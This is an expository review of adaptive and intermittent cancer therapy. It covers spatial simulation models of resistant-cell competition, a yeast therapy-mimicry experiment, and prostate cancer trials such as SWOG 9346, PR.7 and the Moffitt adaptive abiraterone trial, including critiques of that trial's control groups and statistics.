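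A more serious problem is that researchers have rarely measured the payoffs. Salvioli and colleagues took most of the cells' values from an earlier theoretical model and the ratio between the two competition coefficients from the Moffitt group's work on prostate cancer. They set the cost of resistance themselves. They plan to test a wider class of models against data from cell cultures and living organisms. Kaznatcheev and colleagues' lung cancer experiments suggest that this is feasible, at least in a dish.

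The physician's payoffs are harder to establish. Salvioli and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights for each patient. A patient can say how much pain or nausea they would accept for a smaller tumor, but does not experience resistance directly. Yet in this model, the benefit of anticipating the cells' evolution depends entirely on the weight given to resistance.

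## How a tumor's spatial structure holds resistant cells back

In a solid tumor, cells mostly stay where they are and compete with their immediate neighbors for room, oxygen and nutrients. The Lotka-Volterra equations leave this out by treating the tumor as well mixed, so that every cell competes with every other. Two equally resistant cells can fare very differently depending on where they are. One surrounded by sensitive cells has no room to divide, even if the tumor as a whole could still grow a lot, while one at the tumor's growing edge can divide into the space outside.

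### Flat cultures and spheroids

In *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, Bacevic, Noble and colleagues (2017) tested how much spatial structure matters by growing the same cells in a flat layer and in small balls called spheroids. They used human colorectal cancer cells and NU6102, a drug that blocks two of the enzymes that drive cell division. They exposed cells to the drug to obtain a resistant line, which kept growing at 50 micromolar, a concentration that killed many of the original cells. Without the drug, the resistant cells were 90 to 95 percent as fit as the sensitive ones.

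The researchers mixed one resistant cell with every 99 sensitive cells and grew the mixture as a flat layer in a dish. Some cultures got 50 micromolar of the drug, either continuously or for one day in every three. Others got an adaptive dose, which started at 15 micromolar and changed by 20 percent every three days to keep the cell density steady. The high dose eliminated the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones grew freely. Adaptive treatment stopped the sensitive cells from multiplying but had almost no effect on the resistant ones. To keep measuring growth, the researchers had to stop the cells from filling the dish, so the resistant cells always had free space nearby.

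In spheroids, the lower doses worked better. At 50 micromolar, the spheroids stopped growing at first, then grew back quickly and were made up entirely of resistant cells. At 20 micromolar, which stops sensitive cells from growing but leaves many of them alive, the spheroids grew far less and were still overwhelmingly made up of sensitive cells after four weeks.

The spheroids did not get adaptive therapy, though, because the researchers could not wash the drug out without damaging them. Each spheroid stayed at one concentration throughout. The experiment supports the idea that a low dose can suppress resistance better than a high one, but it did not test treatment breaks.

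Crowding may not be the whole explanation. The resistant cells tolerated low oxygen less well than sensitive cells did, and oxygen runs short inside a spheroid. Bacevic and colleagues therefore simulated spheroids in which low oxygen affected both types equally. Over 24 days at 20 micromolar, the typical simulated spheroid grew by 38 percent and ended with 0.8 percent of its cells resistant. At 50 micromolar, it grew by 930 percent and all its cells were resistant by the end.

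When the researchers let simulated cells divide even without free space nearby, resistant cells took over at 20 micromolar too. Removing the fitness penalty of resistance made much less difference than changing where the resistant cells started. They were far more likely to spread if they started near the spheroid's surface, where there was room and oxygen.

### Simulating every cell

The spheroid simulation is an agent-based model, which follows each cell separately instead of describing whole populations with equations. In *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* (2022), Strobl and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind, a flat grid of 100 by 100 squares with these rules:

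- Each cell fills one square and cannot move.
- A cell tries to divide at a fixed average rate. It succeeds only if at least one of the four squares next to it is empty, and the new cell goes into an empty square chosen at random.
- In some simulations, cells also die at random, which empties their squares.
- At the full dose, the drug has a 75 percent chance of killing a sensitive cell that tries to divide and has room to do so.

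Under the last rule, the drug kills only sensitive cells next to an empty square. Each death empties another square, which exposes the cells behind it. A block of sensitive cells therefore shrinks from the outside in, and a resistant nest inside it stays enclosed until the empty space reaches it.

A small example, on a walled grid of seven columns and six rows, shows when this happens. The left column is empty, and the other 36 squares hold 32 sensitive cells (S) and a cluster of four resistant cells (R). To leave out chance, suppose that in each round every resistant cell beside an empty square divides, and every sensitive cell beside one dies if the drug is on and divides if it is off.

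```
Start             3 rounds of drug   4 rounds of drug

. S S S S S S     . . . . S S S      . . . . . S S
. S S S S S S     . . . . S S S      . . . . . S S
. S S S S R R     . . . . S R R      . . . . . R R
. S S S S R R     . . . . S R R      . . . . . R R
. S S S S S S     . . . . S S S      . . . . . S S
. S S S S S S     . . . . S S S      . . . . . S S
```

Each of the first three rounds kills one column of sensitive cells, and the tumor shrinks from 36 cells to 18. The nest has no empty square beside it, so it still has four cells. Under the AT50 rule, the drug now stops. The sensitive cells refill the three columns in three rounds, returning the tumor to its original state.

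If the drug continues instead, the fourth round kills the last column between the nest and the empty space. Two of the resistant cells can now divide. After six rounds the sensitive cells are all dead, the nest has ten cells, and most of the grid is empty.

If the nest starts in the two columns next to the empty one, AT50 can't contain it. Two of its cells can divide right away, and the nest can grow to 16 cells in three rounds. These new cells replace the sensitive cells that the drug kills, so the tumor never shrinks by half and dosing never stops.

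In the first case, the AT50 cycles could go on forever. In Strobl and colleagues' model, the cells usually start out scattered, which gives many nests some room from the beginning, and treatment usually fails in the end.

### Resistant cells that block one another

With three quarters of the grid full and 0.1 percent of the cells resistant, AT50 delayed progression by an average of 15.3 months compared with continuous treatment. These simulations included no cost of resistance and no random cell death. With 1 percent of the cells resistant, the gain fell to 2.5 months. Stopping the drug when the tumor had shrunk by 30 percent instead of 50 percent raised that gain to 6.5 months, because more sensitive cells survived each course.

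Strobl and colleagues also recorded what surrounded each resistant cell and found that, under both treatments, its most common competitor was another resistant cell. As a nest of resistant cells grows, a larger share of its cells are in the interior. For example, a square nest of 100 cells has 36 on its border and 64 inside. Sensitive cells touch only the border cells, but by keeping those from expanding outward, they also keep the interior cells trapped.

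If the same 100 cells form four separate nests of 25, 64 of them are on a border, so more can divide when the drug clears the space around them. To test the effect of separation, the researchers started simulations with eight resistant cells, either in one block or in two blocks of four at various distances. The farther apart the two blocks were, the sooner the tumor progressed under either treatment, and the less time adaptive therapy gained.

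Separating the resistant cells put more of them next to sensitive competitors, but it did not help, because the drug removes sensitive neighbors and leaves resistant ones in place. The two nests also affected each other through the dosing rule. In one simulation, sensitive cells contained one nest while the other escaped. The escaped nest kept the tumor large, so the drug stayed on longer, which eventually let the first nest escape too.

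The benefit also varied by chance. Some simulated tumors stayed under control longer with continuous treatment, usually without being cured. In the most extreme case, control lasted more than 1,800 days longer because all but one of the resistant nests happened to die out. In another tumor, pressure from sensitive cells had made the nests grow in branches. Branched nests have longer borders, so they expanded faster once the drug had cleared the sensitive cells.

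With the same growth and death rates, the spatial model tended to predict a longer time to progression than the well-mixed equations under both treatments, but a smaller relative gain from adaptive therapy, especially when it included turnover. The well-mixed equations may therefore overstate how much turnover helps containment in a solid tumor.

Cells in the grid model cannot push past each other, which makes resistant cells easier to contain. Real tumors also grow in three dimensions, and Strobl and colleagues expect this to give resistant cells more ways to reach open space. But the model leaves out the normal tissue around a tumor, which may also compete with resistant cells.

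In *Spatial heterogeneity and evolutionary dynamics modulate time to recurrence* (2018), Gallaher, Enriquez-Navas and colleagues simulated tumor cells that had a range of resistance levels, instead of only two, and were not tied to a grid. The simulated tumors progressed after about 700 days with adaptive therapy and 400 days with the maximum dose, according to *The impact of the spatial heterogeneity of resistant cells and fibroblasts* (2022). The tumors were harder to control when cells moved around a lot or could change their level of resistance.

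In the same simulations, dose modulation worked better in compact tumors, while dose skipping worked better in invasive tumors, whose cells spread into their surroundings. How well a dosing rule works may therefore depend on how much the tumor cells move, which the mouse studies of adaptive therapy did not measure.

Doctors rarely know how resistant cells are arranged in a patient's tumor. Strobl and colleagues tried to infer it by fitting their model to PSA records from 65 men on intermittent androgen deprivation. In the fitted simulations, men whose PSA rose and fell quickly had many small resistant nests, and men with slower cycles had a few large ones. In the slower group, resistant cells competed almost entirely with one another.

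The researchers advise caution about this result. The model underestimated the PSA peaks of men with fast cycles and could not reproduce some men's cycles at all. PSA reflects only the total amount of tumor, so a different arrangement of cells might produce the same curve.

### Treatment breaks in yeast colonies

In *A microbial therapy-mimicry assay shows how spatial resource dynamics control resistance escape*, Appold, Citak and colleagues (2026) filmed a process in yeast similar to sensitive cells closing in around a resistant nest during a treatment break. Nobody has watched this happen in a patient. They engineered yeast cells that grow at 30°C and stop at 35°C, so warming a colony mimics giving it a drug. Occasionally a cell switches permanently to a form that keeps growing at 35°C, and its fluorescent color changes at the same time, so the researchers could follow every resistant clone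 from the moment it became visible.

Most clones stayed trapped inside the colony. When the researchers kept the colonies warm, clones near the edge began to expand first, followed by those deeper inside. More and more of them reached the edge, where they could keep growing.

In other colonies, the researchers ended the warming after 14 hours, before any clone had escaped. Many clones that had begun to expand then stalled and stayed trapped. Some close to the edge still escaped because the sensitive cells took time to resume growing. When the warm period lasted less than six hours, almost no clones escaped.

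Appold and colleagues think nutrients explain this. Growing sensitive cells at the edge use up most of the nutrients before they reach the interior. Warming stops the sensitive cells' growth, so more nutrients reach the resistant cells inside. A simulation in which the two types competed only for nutrients behaved in much the same way. A resistant cell may therefore need nutrients as well as empty space beside it, and treatment can supply both.

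The experiment is direct evidence that a break in treatment can confine resistant cells again. But warming only paused the sensitive yeast cells, whereas many cancer drugs kill sensitive cells. Blood vessels also carry nutrients through a tumor, so its inner cells may not depend on nutrients from the edge.

### Separate metastases

A patient with metastatic cancer can have many tumors, and cells in one do not compete for space with cells in another. If a metastasis in the spine consists entirely of resistant cells, sensitive cells spared in the pelvis cannot crowd them.

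PSA can hide this problem because it reflects the combined output of all the tumors. Suppose a man starts abiraterone with a PSA of 40, of which 36 comes from a large, sensitive metastasis and 4 from a small, fully resistant one. Under AT50, the large tumor shrinks and regrows, and his PSA moves between 20 and 40 as intended. The resistant tumor grows by 1 percent per day. After 140 days it has quadrupled, but the PSA cycles still look like successful treatment. After about 160 days it produces 20 alone, so his PSA can no longer fall below half of its starting value and the drug never stops again.

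Continuous treatment would not have slowed the resistant tumor, but it would have kept the sensitive one smaller. It would also have made the resistance easier to notice, because PSA would have started to rise during treatment once the sensitive tumor could shrink little further.

*Data from Intermetastatic and Intrametastatic Heterogeneity Shapes Adaptive Therapy Cycling Dynamics* (2023) describes an attempt to learn about individual metastases from the first cycle of adaptive therapy. The study combined PSA records from 16 men with metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer with simulations in which each metastasis grew in its own space and received the same drug. The largest tumors determined how long the cycles lasted, and the number of metastases had no effect. A small resistant tumor could therefore grow for some time without changing the cycles much.

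In general, simulated patients whose metastases differed more from one another did better on continuous treatment. This fits the idea that sensitive cells hold resistant cells back by competing with them, because the two share a tumor less often when the metastases differ more.

These conclusions about individual metastases come mainly from the simulations, since PSA cannot show which tumor is growing. Strobl and colleagues' fits excluded men who developed metastases, so they don't help here. Scans can show one tumor growing while the others shrink, and tumor DNA in the blood can reveal an expanding resistant clone. A steady PSA cycle alone isn't enough for a doctor to catch this kind of failure early.

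## Intermittent androgen deprivation trials in prostate cancer

Doctors gave men breaks from hormone treatment for prostate cancer long before Gatenby's group proposed adaptive therapy. Intermittent androgen deprivation was first described in 1986, and researchers have since compared it with continuous treatment in thousands of men. Their trials are far larger than any trial of adaptive therapy, although the researchers did not time the breaks to keep sensitive cells competing with resistant ones.

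One aim of intermittent therapy was to reduce side effects. Low testosterone, which men may live with for years, can cause impotence, loss of libido and fatigue. During a break from treatment, testosterone can return to normal and these effects can fade. Breaks also save money. *An Update on the Changing Indications for Androgen Deprivation Therapy*, a 2011 review, mentions both motives.

The other aim was to delay resistance, though not through competition. *Intermittent versus Continuous Androgen Deprivation in Prostate Cancer* (Hussain, Tangen and colleagues, 2013) describes the reasoning. In one animal model, the share of androgen-independent stem cells (cells that can start a new tumor) was 500 times as high after the cancer had progressed following androgen withdrawal. If androgen returned before that point, the surviving stem cells might produce a tumor that still depended on it, and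 treatment would work again.

Animal experiments gave conflicting results. In one model, intermittent treatment almost tripled the average time to castration resistance, while in rats it controlled tumors less well than castration did. *Risk of Hormone Escape in a Human Prostate Cancer Model* reports that intermittent treatment also failed in mice with a human prostate tumor. Continuous treatment with the testosterone-lowering drug degarelix stopped every tumor from growing, but 8 of 20 later came back. Another 14 mice got a second dose only after their tumors had doubled in size. Six of those tumors did not respond, and the other eight responded weakly or merely stopped growing.

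### The Bruchovsky trial

Nicholas Bruchovsky, a Canadian physician, led an early trial in men whose PSA was rising after radiotherapy. Bruchovsky, Klotz and colleagues (2006) published its results in *Final results of the Canadian prospective phase II trial*. The 109 men followed this schedule:

- They took the drug cyproterone for four weeks, then cyproterone and leuprolide together, for up to 36 weeks.
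- They stopped if their PSA was below 4 nanograms per milliliter at two checks late in the course.
- During the break, they had a PSA test every four weeks, and they restarted treatment when PSA reached about 10.
- If PSA was still above 4 at the late checks, they left the study.

Bruchovsky compared intermittent therapy to using a flyswatter instead of a sledgehammer. According to Patient Care Online, he told a conference that about 80 percent of the men in his trial were alive after six years, against an expected 70 percent, and that the breaks in treatment seemed to delay resistance. But the trial had no group on continuous treatment, so the men may have lived longer because they were healthier than average.

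Modelers still use the trial because its data are public. According to Browning and colleagues, the records include each man's treatment dates and his PSA about every four weeks. Records from continuous treatment show how fast a tumor shrinks and when it returns. Intermittent treatment records also show how fast the same tumor grows without the drug, which a model needs to predict the effect of a break. Strobl and colleagues used the trial's records to estimate cell turnover and the cost of resistance.

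However, the men took long courses of treatment that drove their PSA very low. A model fitted to their records has to extrapolate to the short courses of AT50, and applying it to the patients in the abiraterone trial also requires extrapolating to men with metastases.

### SWOG 9346 in metastatic disease

Hussain and colleagues ran the largest trial in metastatic disease, Southwest Oncology Group (SWOG) 9346. Between 1995 and 2008, they enrolled 3,040 men with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer that was still hormone-sensitive (castration-sensitive). All the men first had seven months of induction treatment. Those whose PSA was at or below 4 after six and seven months, and not rising, could be randomly assigned to continue treatment or to stop. The researchers randomized 1,749 men and analyzed 1,535 of them.

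Men in the intermittent group restarted treatment when their PSA reached 20, or their original level if that was lower. Their doctors could also restart it at a PSA of 10, or if symptoms appeared. After seven more months of treatment, they could take another break if their PSA was again at or below 4. The typical man spent 47 percent of his time on treatment.

After a median follow-up of 9.8 years, median survival was 5.1 years with intermittent treatment and 5.8 years with continuous treatment. The death rate was 10 percent higher in the intermittent group (hazard ratio 1.10, 90 percent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.23).

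SWOG 9346 was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than the standard one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at a hazard ratio of 1.20. Intermittent treatment would count as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, and as inferior if the whole interval lay above 1. The interval included both values, so the result was inconclusive. The data are compatible with no difference and with a loss larger than the margin.

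Hussain and colleagues stress that the lack of a significant difference does not mean survival was similar. Nearly all of the confidence interval favors continuous treatment, and they think breaks from treatment may shorten survival. Hussain said in a statement from the Rogel Cancer Center that "we cannot even call it comparable."

The margin also turned out to be generous. The researchers chose it when they expected men on continuous treatment to live a median of 35 months, and they considered a loss of seven months unacceptable. Because the men lived much longer than expected, a hazard ratio of 1.20 would have meant losing about a year. The survival curves took four to five years to separate, so a shorter trial could have missed the difference.

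The breaks modestly improved quality of life. Three months after randomization, the share of men reporting erectile dysfunction had fallen by 7 percentage points in the intermittent group and risen by 2 in the continuous group. Mental health scores were about 3 points better in the intermittent group on a 100-point scale. Hussain and colleagues write that these benefits did not last beyond three months, but they also report a 10-point difference in erectile dysfunction at nine months. By 15 months, 78 percent of the intermittent group had resumed treatment. All the men knew which treatment they were getting, so relief at having a break may explain part of the improvement in mental health. Severe side effects were about equally common in the two groups.

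### PR.7 in men with rising PSA

Crook, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2012) reported a more favorable result in *Intermittent Androgen Suppression for Rising PSA Level after Radiotherapy*. Their PR.7 trial enrolled 1,386 men with rising PSA after radiotherapy and no known metastases. Median survival was 8.8 years with intermittent treatment and 9.1 years with continuous treatment, and the researchers concluded that intermittent treatment was non-inferior.

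This still does not show that the two treatments are equal. The non-inferiority margin in PR.7 was a hazard ratio of 1.25. Hussain and colleagues calculate that intermittent treatment could have shortened median survival by 1.8 years and still met that margin.

Most of the men who died during PR.7 died of causes other than prostate cancer. Breaks in treatment affect these deaths much less, so counting them makes the two groups look more alike. *Biochemical recurrence in patients with prostate cancer after primary definitive therapy*, a review, reports 120 deaths from prostate cancer in the intermittent group and 94 in the continuous group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.13). The median follow-up of 6.9 years may have been too short, since cancer deaths tend to come later in men with little disease.

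Some of these men may not have needed treatment yet. According to The Hospitalist's *Which Men Actually Benefited?* (2012), Oliver Sartor, who wrote an editorial about PR.7, called the trial the most definitive comparison so far in nonmetastatic disease. He also noted that a rising PSA would probably have clinical consequences for only a minority of such men. The rest would survive about as long on either schedule, so the one with less treatment would be better for them. Quality of life did improve with breaks in PR.7, and US guidelines recommend intermittent treatment for men in this situation.

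Grisay, Turco and colleagues (2024), in *EORTC 2238 "De-Escalate"*, cite an analysis of nine randomized trials with 5,508 patients. The hazard ratio for death was 1.02, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 1.11. On average, breaks in treatment have little effect on survival, but this average combines men with very different amounts of disease. The review of men with recurrent cancer cites a pooled analysis of 15 trials that also found no major difference in the time to castration resistance. Side effects improved, but the breaks did not delay resistance as hoped.

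### The Moffitt group's explanation

These results seem to count against adaptive therapy, which also relies on treatment breaks. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2017 that the first break in SWOG 9346 came too late. In their model, the long induction period killed nearly all the sensitive cells, and competitive release had already happened by the first break. Zhang and colleagues repeated the argument in 2022, citing the fall in PSA to below 4 as confirmation that few sensitive cells were left.

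A hypothetical patient shows how this could happen. His PSA is 40 when treatment starts. Resistant cells produce 0.2 of that and grow by 1 percent per day during treatment. If he stops after eight weeks, when his PSA has halved to 20, resistant cells produce about 0.35, or less than 2 percent of the total. If he continues for seven months, they produce about 1.7 of a total PSA of 2.2. He then qualifies for a break under the SWOG rule, but three quarters of his remaining cancer is resistant.

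The result depends on how many resistant cells he had at the start. If they were as rare as in the earlier tumor, 25,000 in a billion, they would produce less than 1 percent of his PSA even after seven months. Doctors therefore can't tell from a PSA below 4 whether the remaining cells are sensitive or resistant. The drop in PSA also overstates how many cells have died, because surviving cells make less PSA without androgen.

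Zhang and colleagues offered their explanation four years after the trial's results appeared, based on their own simulations. These modeled abiraterone in castration-resistant cancer, while SWOG 9346 tested initial hormone treatment in hormone-sensitive cancer. After the induction period, the simulated patients received the drug at fixed intervals, whereas the men in the trial restarted treatment according to their PSA.

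The researchers also claim that the model reproduced the trial's finding that the two treatments performed the same, but Hussain and colleagues did not find this. The trial's result is compatible with equal survival, as the model would suggest, but also with intermittent treatment being clearly worse, which the explanation does not predict.

### Evidence from other intermittent trials

In Bruchovsky's trial, a second course of androgen deprivation often worked, even though the first could last 36 weeks. *Prostate-specific antigen dynamics predict individual responses to intermittent androgen deprivation* reports that 79 of the 109 men completed more than one cycle. It classified 55 of the 70 men it analyzed as still responsive and 15 as resistant. If the first course had left mostly resistant cells, the second should usually have failed, so in many of these men sensitive cells must have survived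 in large enough numbers to regrow. However, the men in this trial had less advanced disease than those in SWOG 9346 and may have had fewer resistant cells.

This evidence better fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which sensitive cells may survive a long course but be too few to crowd the resistant ones. In the earlier model of a tumor at half its carrying capacity, resistant cells grow at 50 percent of their full rate before treatment. When the tumor has shrunk by half, they grow at 75 percent. When it has shrunk by 90 percent, as a fall in PSA from 40 to 4 would suggest, they grow at 95 percent, and sensitive cells barely slow them until the tumor regrows.

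Both versions imply that shorter courses or higher PSA thresholds should work better. In two other randomized trials, the South European Urooncological Group (SEUG) trial used an induction period of only three months, and FinnProstate VII used a higher PSA threshold. Both trials included men with locally advanced cancer as well as men with metastases. The table combines figures from Hussain and colleagues and from Grisay and colleagues.

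| Trial | Induction period | PSA required for a break | Result, intermittent against continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWOG 9346 | 7 months | 4 or below | Hazard ratio for death 1.10 (90% interval 0.99–1.23) |
| SEUG | 3 months | Below 4, or 80% below the starting value | Hazard ratio for death 0.99 (95% interval 0.80–1.23) |
| FinnProstate VII | 24 weeks | Below 10, or at least 50% below a starting value under 20 | 43% against 47% died of prostate cancer (P = 0.29) |

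Neither SEUG nor FinnProstate VII showed a clear benefit from intermittent treatment. In SEUG, which had the shortest induction, 106 men in the intermittent group died of cancer, compared with 84 in the continuous group. Fewer men in the intermittent group died of cardiovascular disease (41 compared with 52), so total deaths were almost equal. Intermittent treatment did slightly better in FinnProstate VII, but the difference could have been due to chance.

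These results count against the idea that a long induction period alone kept intermittent therapy from doing better in SWOG 9346. They don't rule out the Moffitt group's explanation, because neither trial stopped treatment as soon as PSA had halved. Even in SEUG, men usually stayed on treatment until PSA had fallen by 80 percent or more. In FinnProstate VII, some men could stop after PSA fell by just half, but not before 24 weeks of treatment.

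### Breaks from newer drug combinations

Doctors now usually treat metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer with androgen deprivation plus a second drug, such as abiraterone or enzalutamide. The combination extends survival, so men stay on treatment longer and have more side effects. Grisay and colleagues designed the De-Escalate trial to test breaks from both drugs. It is for men who have taken the combination for 6 to 12 months and whose PSA has fallen to 0.2 or below. The researchers randomly assign them to continue treatment or to be offered a break, which they can refuse.

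The aim of De-Escalate is to reduce side effects without shortening survival, not to delay resistance. A man whose PSA started at 40 would need a 99.5 percent fall to qualify for a treatment break. If the Moffitt group is right, too few sensitive cells would remain at that point for the break to delay resistance. A clear delay in the trial would therefore count against the Moffitt explanation. Similar results in both arms would be consistent with it but would not confirm it, because breaks might not delay resistance at any PSA level.

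A direct test of the Moffitt group's explanation would randomly assign men with hormone-sensitive cancer to stop treatment when their PSA has halved, to stop after a long induction period, or to continue without breaks. If the explanation is right, stopping early should control the cancer longest, and the other two schedules should perform about the same. ANZadapt, a randomized trial of adaptive therapy due to report in 2027, can show whether early breaks help in castration-resistant cancer, but it does not compare them with late ones.

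## The adaptive abiraterone trial and its critics

The first clinical trial of adaptive therapy opened at the Moffitt Cancer Center in 2015. It applied the AT50 rule to men with metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, and Soboleva and colleagues say its results started the growth of interest in evolutionary therapy. Every man in the trial received adaptive treatment, so the researchers had to judge whether it helped by comparing these men with patients outside the trial. Most of the dispute is about that comparison.

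### The planning model

Zhang and colleagues planned the trial with a Lotka-Volterra model of the three cell types described earlier: testosterone producers (TP), cells that depend on them (T+), and androgen-independent, resistant cells (T−). In the model, the carrying capacity of the T+ cells is 1.5 times the number of TP cells without abiraterone and 0.5 times that number with it. The drug also cuts the carrying capacity of the TP cells from 10,000 to 100 but leaves that of the T− cells at 10,000.

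With 12 of the 22 possible sets of competition coefficients, a tumor contained no T− cells before treatment, and with another 4 it contained a few. With the remaining 6, T− cells made up at least 20 percent of the tumor, and abiraterone never shrank it by half. The trial required patients' PSA to fall by at least half on abiraterone before they could enter, which should have excluded tumors like these.

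In simulations of two patients, adaptive therapy indefinitely prevented resistant cells from taking over, using about 1 percent of the standard dose. The real patients needed about half the standard dose. Zhang and colleagues explained that the model's cells respond to the drug at once, while patients respond gradually and their treatment could change only every four weeks.

### The AT50 rule in practice

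The men had started abiraterone as standard treatment for a cancer that was progressing despite castration. The trial accepted men who were too ill to work if they could look after themselves. It excluded men who took opioids for cancer pain or had liver metastases, which carry a poor prognosis.

Patients came in every four to six weeks for a PSA test and had bone and CT scans every 12 weeks. Cycles lasted from three months to more than a year. Among the first 11 men, one took 87 percent of the standard dose and two took 21 percent.

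Men in the trial often stopped taking abiraterone later than the rule suggests, because the protocol also required a scan to confirm that the tumor had responded. Some stayed on the drug for weeks or months after their PSA had halved, even when it was below 10 percent of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that these men had been overtreated. In their simulations, delays in stopping the drug considerably shortened the time the cancer stayed under control, while delays in restarting it did little harm.

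The adaptive abiraterone trial's investigators argue that the breaks in SWOG 9346 came too late, but some men in their own trial had a similarly deep fall in PSA before a break, which complicates that argument.

### The interim result and Mistry's critique

Zhang and colleagues published their first results in 2017, when 11 men had been in the trial for more than ten months. The primary endpoint was whether PSA still fell by half after two cycles of adaptive therapy. Only four men had completed two cycles, and the drug still worked in all four. One of the 11 men had progressed on scans, at month 11. The researchers calculated that the median time to radiographic progression would be at least 27 months.

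The researchers compared this figure with the medians for two groups on continuous abiraterone. The median was 16.5 months for the 546 men who took abiraterone in COU-AA-302, a phase III trial, and 14 months for 16 men treated by the same doctors at Moffitt. The researchers concluded that men on adaptive therapy did significantly better than both groups, but they urged caution and called for larger trials.

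Hitesh Mistry, a pharmacy researcher at the University of Manchester, disputed this conclusion in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021). Mistry objected that the comparison with COU-AA-302 was between different kinds of patients. The Moffitt trial took only men who had already responded to abiraterone, while COU-AA-302, a phase III trial, enrolled men who had never taken it, including those who would not respond. The Moffitt men could therefore be expected to do better on any schedule.

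Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, largely accepted this. They could not pick out the responders from the phase III data, and they agreed that the longer control might reflect a more favorable group of patients. They had therefore added the 16 Moffitt patients, who had all responded too.

Mistry objected to the Moffitt comparison because the 2017 paper gave no information about the 16 men's prognosis. Lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase, hemoglobin and other blood measurements help predict how long a man will do well on abiraterone. If the adaptive group started with better values, it might have progressed later for that reason alone.

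In reply, Zhang and colleagues published tables of both groups, which by then included 17 men on adaptive therapy. The groups had similar sites of metastasis and did not differ significantly in PSA level or Gleason score, which grades how abnormal the cancer cells look. But with 16 or 17 men in each group, a test can miss quite large differences. Hemoglobin was above 10 in all the men. Doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, and the reply gives no figures for alkaline phosphatase, so Mistry's question remains open for two of his three examples.

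Mistry concluded that evidence for the superiority of adaptive therapy "still does not exist" and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomized trial showed otherwise. Zhang and colleagues answered that theirs was a pilot trial, meant to show that the approach could work, and called their comparison groups "imperfect controls". They had planned a randomized trial next, but doctors had begun to prescribe abiraterone earlier, before the cancer became castration-resistant. The team instead started another trial in those patients, again without a control group.

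The reply also leaves unclear how the comparison group was formed. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues wrote that all 16 men had been eligible for the trial and had chosen standard treatment, but in 2017 they had written that some of the men were treated before the trial opened. Those men could not have chosen between the two schedules, and they may have had fewer drugs to turn to after abiraterone failed.

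Selection may also have affected the adaptive group. The papers describe the 17 men as "evaluable", and their patient numbers run from 1001 to 1020, with three missing. The missing numbers may belong to men who never qualified, but if they belong to men who left early, excluding those men could have made the results look better.

### The final results

Zhang and colleagues reported longer follow-up in 2022. Both groups' times to progression refer to scans, not PSA.

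| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous abiraterone (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 67 | 68 |
| Median Gleason score | 8 | 7 |
| Mean PSA before abiraterone | 29.7 | 36.5 |
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the last report | 7 | 0 |

Four men on adaptive therapy were still cycling without progression after 53 to 70 months. On average, the men took no abiraterone for 46 percent of their time in the trial.

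The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues reported a p value below 0.001, which does not fit this interval. On a logarithmic scale, a 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error here is about 0.36. The logarithm of 0.41 is −0.89, about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p value of about 0.014. Different tests can give somewhat different p values, but a more than tenfold gap is hard to explain that way.

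Even by this calculation, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in survival. But a p value cannot separate the effect of the schedule from other differences between the groups. The researchers did not assign the men randomly, and they found the comparison group by reviewing patient charts. Men who join a trial with monthly visits may be fitter or better supported than men who decline. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their reply to Mistry that some men went on to trials of new drugs after adaptive therapy failed, which may have lengthened their lives.

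The comparison group may also have done worse than responders usually do. Selecting men who respond to abiraterone should lengthen the time to progression, yet the median in this group was two months shorter than in COU-AA-302, which did not select for response. Zhang and colleagues instead cite a study of routine care in which the median was 13.0 months. Patients in phase III trials are often healthier than those in ordinary clinics, so either figure could be the fairer standard. The median with adaptive therapy was 33.5 months, so the choice of standard explains only a small part of the gap.

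### Progression during a break

The two groups' times to progression may not measure the same thing. A man on continuous abiraterone was counted as having progressed if a scan showed tumor growth, but a man whose tumors grew during a break from the drug could restart it and return to the adaptive cycles.

Suppose a man's scan shows new growth at month 18, during a break from abiraterone. He restarts the drug, his tumors respond, and his cancer progresses on the drug at month 32. His time to progression is 32 months under the trial's rule and 18 months if the first growth counts.

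The trial's rule is reasonable because growth during a break does not show that the tumor has become resistant, and a doctor may care most about how long the drug keeps working. But the rule can make adaptive therapy look better on time to progression, which usually also shows how long a patient lives without a growing tumor. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, the average time to progression under AT50 was 23 months longer when growth during a break did not count, which is more than the difference between the two groups at Moffitt.

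The simulated tumors were much simpler than real ones, and the size of the effect in the trial depends on how many men's scans worsened during a break from treatment. Overall survival avoids this problem because a death counts the same on either schedule. The survival difference is therefore more convincing, although the other biases could still affect it.

More frequent scanning probably worked against adaptive therapy, because extra scans usually reveal progression sooner. *Budget Impact of Adaptive Abiraterone Therapy for Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer* (Mason, Burkett and colleagues, 2020), an economic study of Moffitt patients, reported annual imaging costs of $6,593 per man on adaptive therapy and $2,672 on continuous treatment, a difference that arose because the trial required extra scans.

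### Refitting the model to the trial

After the trial, Zhang and colleagues combined the T+ and TP cells into one sensitive population and fitted the simpler model to the men's PSA records. They estimated the growth rate of sensitive cells from the rise in PSA before treatment, and that of resistant cells from the rise after continuous treatment had failed. They then estimated how strongly sensitive cells affect resistant ones by finding the value that best fit both groups of men together. This gave the competition coefficient of about 6 that Xie and colleagues later used. Before the trial, Zhang and colleagues had assumed a ratio of about 2.

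With a coefficient of 2, resistant cells increase during treatment and hold steady during breaks, so adaptive therapy eventually fails. With a coefficient of 6, they decline during breaks and almost disappear after three or four well-timed cycles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened in the four men who were still cycling after more than four years. They also simulated each man in the comparison group and concluded that every one would have done better on adaptive therapy.

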